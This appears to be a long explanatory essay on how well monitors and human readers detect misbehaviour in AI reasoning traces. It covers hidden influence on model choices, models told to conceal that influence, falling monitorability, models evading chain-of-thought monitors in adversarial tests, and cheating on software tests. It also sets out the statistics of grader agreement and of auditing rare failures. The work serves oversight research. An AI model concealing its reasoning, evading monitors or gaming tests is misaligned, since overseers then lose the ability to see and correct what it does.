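Duzan and Stickland used interventions to compare two kinds of influence. In the implicit version, a user mentions an irrelevant detail in passing, such as an email provider's lobbying against open-source projects. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on the detail and keep it out of its reasoning. They tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task. They gave a monitor based on GPT-5 the reasoning and told it exactly which detail to look for, which is much more help than a monitor of live traffic would get.

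The table gives the share of real shifts in behaviour for which the monitor reported influence.

| Task | Implicit influence | Explicit influence, with an instruction to conceal it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, poems, job candidates or medical urgency | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 19% | 60% |
| Choosing a code library | 93% | 94% |

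Models told to hide the influence often gave it away by discussing the instruction in their traces. When they weren't told to hide anything, they frequently changed their answers without writing down why. The implicit hint on the multiple-choice questions was a set of worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. Excluding Grok 3 Mini, the monitor caught the hint's influence in only 5% of the cases where the answer changed.

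To validate the monitor, the researchers had a person label 120 cases by answering the same question from the model's chain of thought, without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The person and the monitor agreed on 88.3% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73. That is good agreement by the usual standards, but those two numbers alone may not show that the monitor works.

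But the behaviour had shifted in all 120 cases. The person and the monitor both reported influence in 30 of them and both reported none in 76. They disagreed in the other 14, mostly because the monitor counted a detail that the model had mentioned and then dismissed. Measured against the intervention, the 76 cases are shared misses. They show that agreement can be high even when misses are frequent, because agreement measures whether two readers find the same thing in a text, and an influence may not appear there in a form they recognise. They don't give an error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked twice as many of the monitor's misses as its detections.

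A person reading the same traces would probably have caught few of the shifts that the monitor missed. The human reader found influence in only 4 of the 80 sampled cases that the monitor had missed. For implicit influence on everyday choices, the reader accepted 4 of 5 detections and found 1 of 10 misses. If those proportions held across the whole task, the reader would detect about 21% of the shifts, compared with 16% for the monitor. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 15 cases.

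Using other models as monitors didn't help much either. Duzan and Stickland scored the same traces with five monitors, which used three models and several prompts. Even when a case counted as detected if any of the five flagged influence, the detection rate rose only to 27% on everyday choices and 21% on the multiple-choice questions.

In some of these apparent misses, the hint may have had no effect, and the two readers would have been right to say so. For everyday choices, the researchers kept any scenario where a model made the same choice in at least four of five trial runs. A model that splits 80–20 would switch a fifth of the time by chance, and the switch rates with the hint were only 31% to 53%. Chance is a less likely explanation in the rating task, where the researchers compared 20 ratings with the detail against 20 without it and kept only statistically significant shifts. The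 monitor still missed 43% of those. Anthropic doesn't release the raw traces of the three Claude models, so for them the monitor saw only summaries, which may have left out some of the evidence.

The monitor also made the opposite mistake. On everyday choices with explicit instructions, it reported influence in about 39% of the cases where the model had not changed its choice. The traces in these cases still discussed the instruction.

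A well-meant instruction can make a reasoning trace less informative without removing the influence on the model's choice. When the researchers told models to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience, detection of implicit influence on everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the models switched their choices almost as often as before. The traces looked more objective, so a developer who judged the instruction by reading them would have thought it had worked.

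Detection improved when the model had to work out how the detail related to the choice. In one version, a chain of corporate owners separated the company from the bad conduct by several steps, and detection rose from 12% to 51% on comparable everyday choices. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning has to pass through the text. But the two strongest Claude models could follow 6-step chains without writing anything down and needed 15-step chains instead, so the length at which reasoning has to be written down may grow as models improve.

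A developer can sometimes get more text to judge by asking a model follow-up questions after it answers. OpenAI asked models, for example, whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning along with the original. Monitorability generally improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly, though OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

### Do activations give a better answer?

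Readers of a trace can agree and still be wrong about what caused the answer, so a label from inside the model is appealing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. They divided each trace into steps and used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate internal state into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the written reasoning had reached that answer.

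The two matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven sets of problems. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five types. The most common type, at 58%, was the "confabulated step", in which the text continues while the probability hardly changes. In one example, the probability was above 0.8 from the first step, and the model wrote more than 30 further steps.

Three model judges then assigned one of the five types to each of 300 cases. They agreed well by Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance (0.78), but their majority verdict matched the activation-based label in only 24% of cases. If the labels are right, the majority was wrong in the other 76%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning written after the decision looks like ordinary deliberation to anyone who reads only the text.

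There are good reasons to doubt that the labels are right, most of them in the paper's own appendices. The judges gave one label to a whole case, while the 58% figure counts individual steps. If a model settles on an answer early and then writes 20 more steps, that counts as one case of "premature convergence" and also as 20 confabulated steps. The judges chose premature convergence 82% of the time. In a pool of 12,004 cases, whenever the automated detectors found premature convergence, they also found at least one of the other types, so a judge could name a real feature of a case and still fail to match its label.

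That heavy use of one label also makes the judges' agreement less impressive, since three judges who always chose that label would agree perfectly. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was only 0.362. Each judge also received summary signals from the detection system, so the 24% isn't a clean test of what can be learned from the text alone.

The detectors also have problems. They track the probability of the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one can register as undecided. The rule for a confabulated step requires only a mismatch and a nearly flat probability, so it can include steps where the text has already reached the answer but the lens shows no commitment. A design feature of Gemma 3 27B compresses the probabilities, and all 5,880 of that model's mismatches were labeled confabulated. Leaving the model out lowers the overall share only to 56.5%, so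 it doesn't explain the result, but it shows that the label can be an artifact of the measurement.

Li and colleagues found that replacing the text of purely confabulated steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered it more. In a check of 314 cases, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. This makes it plausible that models write a fair amount of reasoning that their answers don't need, but it doesn't make the five labels a sound standard for grading judges, and the 24% is weak evidence of how accurate the judges were. Three people also labelled 100 cases and agreed with each other about as well as the models did (AC1 0.71), but the paper doesn't report how often their labels matched the detectors'.

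Even perfect versions of these labels would show only when an answer formed, which is evidence about what caused the answer but not about the model's intent. A student who sees the answer at once and then writes out the proof isn't cheating, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily misbehaving.

### How readable are traces now?

This evidence comes from particular models, and traces are changing. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities reported on CoT controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its reasoning trace when told to, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't do this would probably struggle to keep a bad plan out of its trace, so low scores are good news for monitoring. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of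 the time on traces of 10,000 characters. Across more than 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%.

Low controllability is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but not about implicit influence, where models left out the reason without being asked to. The study tested models that were following instructions, and a model with its own goal might behave differently.

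Six months later, Forkast, a trade publication, reported that controllability had risen from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. Those figures may not be comparable with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4, because scores fall as traces get longer. The increase between the two newer models is still large, and it makes the March study much less reassuring.

Astra's system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model, also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. The card defines the decrease as the trace containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. Replacing the monitor with a human reviewer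 wouldn't restore the missing information.

OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, which tell the model to avoid detection. It has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, where a model hides its real reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This affects how much harm to expect, but less visible misbehaviour is harder to count, so it matters whether OpenAI got those results by reading traces or by checking what the model did.

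It isn't clear why monitorability fell. Forkast blames Astra's design, which can run a computation through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes the next word, so more of the computation happens outside the text. But the experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) didn't claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. They worried mainly that other companies would copy it and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque to people.

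## How is agreement between an automated grader and human readers measured?

Human judgment is the natural standard for what a trace contains, so researchers test a grader by having people label some of the same traces and comparing the two sets of labels. A single agreement figure can mislead, because two graders can each match a person on 90 of 100 traces while one finds nine in ten of the cases the person marked and the other finds two in seven.

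### From a labelling guide to a held-out test

Measuring agreement starts with a labelling guide, which defines each label and settles borderline cases in advance. Without one, two careful readers can disagree because they interpret the labels differently. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) labels the reasoning of models answering questions that test for social stereotypes. Under its guide, a trace shows overthinking if, for example, it returns to the same answer options more than three times. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but two readers who count will usually get the same result.

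In a small pilot, two of the researchers labelled 12 traces and hardly agreed on some labels, which showed where the guide failed. Cohen's kappa was 0.25 for whether the model acknowledged possible bias, and 0 for whether it reflected on the task itself. After they revised the guide, kappa on the same 12 traces was 1.00 for six of the seven labels they could score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both researchers had already seen the traces and may have remembered them. Testing the revised guide on new traces would have shown whether it had improved.

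Next, at least two people label the main sample without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. A reader who knows the grader's verdict may look for reasons to accept it, which inflates the agreement. Having a second reader shows how well people agree with each other. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 10 people scored 50 traces each without seeing the grader's scores, but no trace had two readers. On a scale from 1 to 5, 78% of the scores from the grader, GPT-4o-mini, were within one point of the person's. Without a second reader, we can't tell whether another person would have agreed more often than the grader did. Agreement within one point is also a weak test, since two raters choosing scores at random would meet it 52% of the time.

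The readers then settle their disagreements by discussion, a third opinion or a majority vote, which keeps one person's mistakes out of the reference labels. They should also save their original labels, which are needed to measure how well people agree, because agreement is 100% by construction once the disagreements are settled.

Finally, the researchers split the labelled traces in two. They compare models and prompts on one part and test the best combination on the other. If they tried 20 prompts on the same 100 traces and reported the best score, some of that score would be luck. Ramineni and colleagues compared judge models and prompts on 21 traces, chose DeepSeek-V3.2 with detailed examples in its prompt, and held back 86 traces for the final test. (That makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 100.) But their table of results for each label covers the full set, including traces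 they used to choose the judge, so its figures may be slightly too high.

The choice of traces also affects the measured agreement. Ramineni and colleagues drew about 80% of their sample from wrong answers, although the two models got fewer than 10% of all the questions wrong. This gives readers more of the interesting behaviour to label, but the agreement figures then apply to an unusual mix of traces.

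### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose a person and a grader each decide whether n traces show some behaviour. Both mark *a* of them, only the grader marks *b*, only the person marks *c*, and neither marks *d*. Raw agreement is the share of traces on which they give the same answer:

p_o = (a + d) / n

Some of this agreement would happen even if neither had read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

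κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p_H × p_G + (1 − p_H) × (1 − p_G)

Here p_H is the share of traces the person marks and p_G is the share the grader marks. The chance term, p_e, is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term:

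AC1 = (p_o − p_γ) / (1 − p_γ), where p_γ = 2π(1 − π) and π = (p_H + p_G) / 2

For Q labels rather than two, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, gives AC1's chance term as the sum of π_q(1 − π_q) over all labels, divided by Q − 1. As a behaviour becomes rare, this term approaches 0, while kappa's approaches 1 because two people who almost always answer "no" would nearly always agree by luck. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's argument that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, and that kappa is flawed because it can.

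### Two tables with 90% agreement

These invented counts show how much the chance term matters. In one set of 100 traces, the behaviour is common:

| Common behaviour | Grader marks it | Grader doesn't | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person marks it | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Person doesn't | 5 | 45 | 50 |

In the other set, it is rare:

| Rare behaviour | Grader marks it | Grader doesn't | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
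| Person marks it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Person doesn't | 5 | 88 | 93 |

Raw agreement is 90% for both behaviours. For the common behaviour, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. AC1 is also 0.80, because its chance term is 0.5 too.

For the rare behaviour, agreement on the same labels looks poor by kappa but excellent by AC1. Kappa's chance term, p_e, is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.870, so kappa is 0.030 / 0.130, or about 0.23. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.130, so AC1 is 0.770 / 0.870, or about 0.89.

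The grader found only 2 of the 7 cases that the person marked. Its 90% agreement comes almost entirely from the 88 traces that neither of them marked. A grader that never marked anything would agree with the person more often, on 93 traces. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC1 would be about 0.92, which is higher than the AC1 of the grader that found two cases.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 partly because of it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls a low kappa for a rare illness highly contradictory when raw agreement is high. I think the low kappa is more useful than the high agreement for judging a monitor, because monitors exist to catch the rare cases.

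Kappa changes with the base rate, however, even if the grader's error rates don't. The grader in the common-behaviour table has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If the behaviour were present in 7% of traces, the same error rates would lower kappa from 0.80 to about 0.51. This makes it hard to compare kappas from studies with different base rates, a limitation that *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* also notes.

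The verbal scales for these numbers don't help much. The widely used Landis and Koch scale labels a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". In the comparison of kappa and AC1, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1, so changing the formula moved their agreement from moderate to substantial. The radiology overview advises against using that scale for AC1.

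Pradhan and Goley (2026) provide a real example of a rare label in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave models workplace chats in which several sources disagreed, sometimes with one source citing impossible statistics. Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled how each reasoning trace treated that source, and one author labelled 100 randomly chosen traces without seeing the grader's labels. The author and the grader agreed 98% of the time on whether a trace noted a conflict of interest, but kappa was only 0.49. The author had marked three traces as noting one, and the grader had found only one of those three. If the grader had found one more, kappa would have risen to about 0.80.

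Publishing the four counts, as Pradhan and Goley do, is best because readers can then calculate all three statistics, plus the recall and precision that a developer needs.

### More readers or more labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of readers per trace, who can be different people each time. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026) used it for 84 passages from reasoning traces. Seven people took part, and three of them labelled each passage with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing labels, for example when a reader runs out of time, and it works for categories, rankings and numerical scores.

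Weighted kappa is for ordered labels, where some disagreements are worse than others. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked models to assess company documents with ambiguous signs of a safety problem. A panel of three models, one of which was also being tested, then rated each assessment as conservative, neutral or permissive. With the usual quadratic weights, confusing conservative with permissive counts four times as much as confusing either with neutral. Two people who rated 100 of the assessments agreed on 76, for a kappa of 0.56 without weights and 0.81 with them. Because the weighted kappa is higher, most of their disagreements must have been between neighbouring ratings.

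The extra credit that weighted kappa gives for near misses is reasonable if those misses do little harm. But if a developer escalates everything rated permissive and nothing rated neutral, confusing the two ratings leads to the wrong escalation decision, and weighted kappa will overstate how well the grader works for that purpose.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. GPT-5 matched the majority of Jeong and colleagues' readers on 76% of passages, about the same raw agreement as So's two readers. Its kappa was higher, at 0.72, because two raters choosing among eight labels rarely match by chance.

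Researchers can also raise kappa by leaving out a troublesome category. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a person and a grader sorted 50 changed answers into two types of failure and "other", with a kappa of 0.63. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.85 on 40 cases for the distinction between the two named types. The higher figure is the relevant one for the paper's argument, but it leaves out 8 of the 11 disagreements. Those were about whether a case belonged to either type, which a monitor also has to decide.

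### How well do graders match people on traces?

Studies from 2026 range from near-perfect agreement to little better than chance, and much of the difference seems to come from the question.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on maths problems, many of them impossible because information was missing or contradictory. Llama-3.3-70B graded the traces on a simple question, whether the model treated the problem as solvable. Two of the authors labelled 100 traces. Kappa was 0.94 between the grader and each author, and 0.96 between the two authors. If the two answers were about equally common, a kappa of 0.94 means about three disagreements in 100 traces.

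The grader's prompt left little room for disagreement because it instructed the grader to ignore whether the reasoning was correct, count failed attempts as attempts, and use the model's final position if that position changed. Models also tend to state explicitly that a problem can't be solved.

Pradhan and Goley got a kappa of 0.39 between the grader and a person on whether a trace deferred to the source. The grader applied the label to 79 traces and the person to 54, because it isn't obvious when relying heavily on a source becomes deferring to it. They weren't generally bad at reading the traces, since their kappa on whether the same traces endorsed the source was 0.74.

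Broad labels for an agent's behaviour can be even harder to agree on. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and the model GPT-OSS-120B labelled 56 steps from eight agent runs. The person marked reasoning in 8 steps and the model in 18, with a kappa of 0.14. For planning, which a generous reader could see in nearly everything an agent writes, the counts were 11 and 22, with a kappa of 0.22.

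Ramineni and colleagues dropped any label with a kappa below 0.3, which removed two of their eight. One was "unresolved", for which the grader had 77% accuracy but a kappa of 0.07, so a rule based on accuracy might well have kept it. This precaution was sensible because the grader then labeled about 250,000 traces that no person would check.

The threshold was lenient, though. The researchers kept "outside topical knowledge", the use of facts about the topic that weren't in the question, despite a kappa of 0.30 and only 64% accuracy. Dropping an unreliable label makes a dataset cleaner, but a developer that drops a label for deception still needs to find deception, a problem these researchers didn't have. It has to write a better question, find a better grader or have people do the reading.

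*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), listed in the table below, is a study of models working in teams. Four experts and an automated judge looked for errors, including values a model had made up, at several stages of the teams' transcripts.

| Study and question | Grader with people (κ) | People with each other (κ) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Xiros and colleagues: did the model treat the problem as solvable? | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.96 |
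| So: was the assessment permissive or not? | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Jeong and colleagues: which of eight operations is this? | 0.72, against the majority | 0.67 (Fleiss) |
| *The Collaboration Tax*: which values did a model make up? | 0.71, against the majority | 0.40 (Fleiss) |
| Ramineni and colleagues: six labels they kept | 0.30 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 1.00, on the revised pilot only |
| Pradhan and Goley: five labels for how a trace treats a source | 0.39 to 0.75 | One reader only |
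| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*: reasoning and planning | 0.14 and 0.22 | One reader only |

So's panel rated the models' assessments as well as their reasoning, so that row is not purely about reading traces.

### People as the yardstick

Studies compare a grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, because the level of agreement to expect from the grader depends on how well people agree. A grader's kappa of 0.70 with people might be disappointing on a question where people reach 0.95 with each other, but it is about as high as could be expected where they reach 0.68.

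By this standard, So's panel did well. When ratings were grouped as permissive versus everything else, the panel agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. With all three ratings, the panel was much closer to one person (kappa 0.82) than to the other (0.55), while the two people had a kappa of 0.56 with each other. One of the two had expertise in safety and compliance, but the results table doesn't identify which. The result is less encouraging if the panel was closer to the person without that expertise.

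People's agreement with each other can also set a standard that the grader fails to reach. *TRACE* (2026) covers conversations in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its rules. On the action label, two people reached a weighted kappa of 0.92 with each other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.82 with one and 0.81 with the other. The paper describes the model's labels as comparable in quality to human ones, which is fair for some of the other labels, where the gaps were 0.01 to 0.06, but less so for the action label.

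Low agreement between human readers makes the test too easy for an automated grader to pass. If two people can't agree on what counts as deferring, a grader can match their level of agreement without identifying deferring reliably. The researchers should rewrite the labeling guide before comparing the grader with human readers.

Agreement scores for the grader and the human readers should also be measured against the same kind of reference. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the judge's kappa on made-up values was 0.71 against the experts' majority vote, while the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.40. The paper attributes the gap to the majority vote, which cancels out individual differences in where to draw the line. That is plausible, but each expert would probably also have agreed more with a majority than with one colleague, so the two numbers don't show that the judge was better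 than an expert.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon and colleagues, offers a fairer comparison. The test leaves out one human reader at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted reader better matches the remaining readers. It therefore needs at least three readers, though a modest number of labelled examples is enough.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have labelled 100 traces. The researchers first leave Ana out and compare both her labels and the grader's with Ben's and Carla's. The grader is closer on 12 traces, Ana is closer on 8, and they tie on 80, so the grader is at least as close as Ana on 92 traces and Ana at least as close as the grader on 88. The test checks whether the difference is statistically significant, after adding a small allowance in the grader's favour because it is cheaper than a person. The researchers then repeat this for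 Ben and Carla. If the grader passes the test against at least half of the readers, they can justify using it in place of people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace human annotators. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones they tested, and the prompt affected how well a model judged. A pass applies only to the grader, prompt and question tested.

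The test is unreliable for rare behaviour if it counts plain matches. If three people each mark 7 traces in 100, and every pair agrees as in the rare-behaviour table, any two of them match on 90 traces. A grader that marks nothing matches each of them on 93, so it would do better than all three people without finding a single case. Comparison with human readers also can't reveal what all the readers miss, such as the implicit influences that neither the person nor the monitor found in the traces.

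### How much can 100 labels settle?

Many of these studies used about 100 labelled traces, which is enough to tell a good grader from a terrible one but often too few for finer distinctions. For the common-behaviour table, an approximate standard error for kappa is:

√[p_o(1 − p_o) / n] / (1 − p_e) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) / 0.5 = 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06

The 95% confidence interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or about 0.68 to 0.92. Halving its width would take 400 labels, or about 33 hours of reading per person at five minutes a trace.

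In So's comparison, agreement was 0.68 between the two people and 0.71 between the panel and one of them. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the data are consistent with the panel being as good as a person or somewhat worse.

This uncertainty also affects the 0.3 threshold. By the same formula, the interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.48 for the label that Ramineni and colleagues kept at 0.30, and roughly 0.02 to 0.34 for "missing logic", which they dropped at 0.18. With another 100 traces, they could easily have kept "missing logic" and dropped the other label.

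Recall for a rare behaviour is much less certain still, because it depends only on the cases that people marked. Two out of seven is 29%, but Wilson's method for small samples gives a 95% interval from about 8% to 64%, so the grader could be missing nearly all cases or catching most of them. To find 50 cases of a behaviour that occurs in 7% of traces, people would have to read about 700 random traces. For a behaviour that occurs in one trace in a thousand, they would have to read about 50,000. Testing how well a monitor catches rare misbehaviour therefore requires methods other than reading random traces.

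These calculations treat each trace as independent evidence. The 56 steps in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* came from only eight runs, and steps from the same run tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated steps would.

### Which way the disagreements run

Kappa stays the same if the person and the grader swap places, so it doesn't distinguish false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss, from missed cases, which nobody sees. Suppose that out of 100 traces, both mark 45 and neither marks another 45. If only the grader marks the remaining 10, it has found everything the person found and added 10 false alarms. If only the person marks them, the grader has missed 10 of 55 cases, or 18%. Kappa is 0.80 either way.

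One-sided disagreement also distorts rates. If a grader wrongly adds a label to 10 traces and wrongly omits it from 10 others, the errors cancel and its count is still right. In Pradhan and Goley's study, the grader alone applied the label for deferring to the source in 27 cases, and the human reader alone applied it in 2. As a result, the grader labeled 79% of traces as deferring, while the reader labeled 54%. Pradhan and Goley attribute this to a difference in threshold and don't use the label for any of their main claims.

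Errors in a consistent direction are easier to correct than scattered ones. A developer might add a borderline example to the prompt or raise the score at which the grader applies the label. Readers can also infer whether a published number is likely to be too high or too low. For a separate task, Pradhan and Goley had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether models had spotted the specific flaw in a claim. The grader disagreed with the human reader on 5 of 100 cases, and each time the human gave credit and the grader didn't. The paper's detection rates are therefore probably a little low.

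Their argument is much weaker when they apply it to whether a trace questioned the source's statistics. They conclude that the grader was conservative and that their reported rates are probably a lower bound. The grader found 13 of the 24 traces the person marked, missed the other 11, and marked 8 that the person didn't. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8 would happen about two times in three, so there is little sign that the grader tended to mark either fewer or more traces than the person.

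A grader's bias matters less when researchers compare two conditions, as long as the bias is the same in both. One study tested whether telling models to maximise profit made them more permissive about safety risks. The profit-minded reasoning in the traces could itself have changed the panel's ratings, so the panel rated all 3,600 assessments again with the traces hidden. About 94% of the ratings stayed the same, and the measured increase in permissive assessments under the profit instruction was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when the traces were visible.

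## How can a monitor be tested when misbehaviour is rare?

Suppose testers collect 1,000 traces that contain misbehaviour and 1,000 that don't. A monitor that flags 900 of the bad traces and one of the harmless ones looks excellent on this test. Its recall is 90%, its false positive rate is 0.1%, and all but one of its 901 flags are correct. It matches the reference labels on 95% of the traces, which gives a kappa of 0.90.

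### The same monitor on ten million trajectories

Now suppose a developer runs the monitor on 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are bad, and its error rates stay the same. It flags 90 of the bad trajectories and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its 10,090 or so flags are correct. Reading the flagged trajectories at ten minutes each takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person, who would find a bad one about once every 19 hours. Kappa falls from 0.90 to about 0.02.

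Developers can reasonably use a balanced test set to estimate a monitor's recall and false positive rate. But precision, kappa and workload also depend on how common misbehaviour is, so they can change in live use even if the monitor hasn't become any worse. Their values on a balanced test set are therefore almost useless for predicting live performance.

The table shows how the workload changes with the false positive rate, if recall stays at 90%.

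| False positive rate | Flags | Share of flags that are real | Hours of reading |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100,090 | 0.09% | 16,680 |
| 0.1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | 1,680 |
| 0.01% | 1,090 | 8% | 182 |
| 0.001% | 190 | 47% | 32 |

Recall hardly affects the workload, since a monitor that caught all 100 bad trajectories would add only ten flags. The false positive rate affects it far more, and 1,000 harmless test cases are too few to measure that rate. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.3% would raise no false alarms on those 1,000 cases about one time in 20. On the live traffic, it would raise 30,000 false flags, which would take reviewers 5,000 hours to read.

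Almost all live traffic is harmless, so a developer can estimate a monitor's false positive rate by running it on that traffic and counting the flags. In OpenAI's figures from March 2026, there were about 1,000 alerts from an assumed 20 million trajectories. Even if every alert was wrong, the false positive rate was no more than 0.005%.

### Why the flags don't reveal recall

Reviewers who read all 10,090 flags would find the 90 real cases and know the monitor's precision exactly, but they would not know its recall, because any cases it missed would be in the unflagged traffic. Those 90 cases would be 90% of the bad trajectories if the traffic contained 100, but only 1% if it contained 9,000.

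A fall in the number of flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it has become better at evading detection. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that evaluators would catch more serious problems too. METR also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection.

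The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for the models as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If a monitor flags GPT-6.2 Astra half as often as GPT-6 Astra on the same work, the newer model may be misbehaving less, or the monitor may be catching a smaller share of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also notes that when safeguards block an action, the company can't learn what the model would have done without them.

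### What an audit sample can bound

Reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories is the direct way to look for misses. If a share *m* of the unflagged trajectories is bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a clean sample of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. (This is a share of unflagged traffic. It isn't the miss rate that some benchmarks report, which is a share of the bad cases.)

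A limit of 0.1% across nearly 10 million unflagged trajectories allows up to about 10,000 misses. After 500 hours of reading, the developer would know only that the monitor had caught 90 bad trajectories and missed between zero and 10,000, so its recall could be anywhere from less than 1% to 100%.

Showing that the monitor catches at least half of the bad trajectories would take far more reading. The developer would have to rule out more than 90 misses, which requires a sample of about 333,000 trajectories in which reviewers find no misses. Reading that sample would take 55,500 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work for one person.

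These limits also assume readers recognise every bad case they see. If they recognise only half, the limit for 3,000 clean reads doubles to 0.2%, or about 20,000 misses. Readers may do much worse than that when the evidence isn't in the text, as with the implicit influences that Duzan and Stickland studied. Giving readers the tool logs and file histories as well as the traces would help them catch misbehaviour that leaves a record there.

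Audit samples are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If 1% of the unflagged trajectories are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. With a modest audit, a developer can therefore learn within a week that a monitor is badly broken, for example because a software update stopped it from receiving tool results.

A model can read a much larger sample than people can. OpenAI has a model read a random 5% of the traffic that its probes clear. Each bad case that later layers confirm in that sample suggests roughly 19 more in the 95% that only the probes checked. This gives OpenAI a running but incomplete estimate of what the probes miss.

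### Sampling by the monitor's score

Auditors can find more misses in the same number of hours by reading more of the trajectories that scored just below the monitor's threshold. If the scores are informative, a trajectory that scored 65 under a threshold of 70 is more likely to contain misbehaviour than one that scored 2.

Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged trajectories scored between 40 and 69, and the other 9.97 million scored below 40. The auditors read 2,000 from the upper group and 1,000 from the lower group, for the same 3,000 in total. They then weight each bad case by the number of trajectories it represents. A bad case in the upper group counts as 10, because they read one in ten, and a bad case in the lower group counts as 9,970.

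If the auditors find nothing in the upper group, there are probably no more than about 30 misses in it. Reading 3,000 trajectories purely at random couldn't have shown this, because only about six of them would have come from that group. But the auditors learn less about the lower group. If they find nothing in 1,000 of its trajectories, there could still be up to about 30,000 misses, three times as many as before. A single bad case there would add nearly 10,000 to the estimate.

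This method works well when the monitor only narrowly misses misbehaviour, but badly when it is confidently wrong. The Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic looks like a case of confident error, since the model's reasoning may well have lowered the scores of many actions that deserved attention. A partial remedy is to select cases using the scores of a different monitor, such as one that reads only actions, and to review those where the two monitors disagree most.

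### Planted cases

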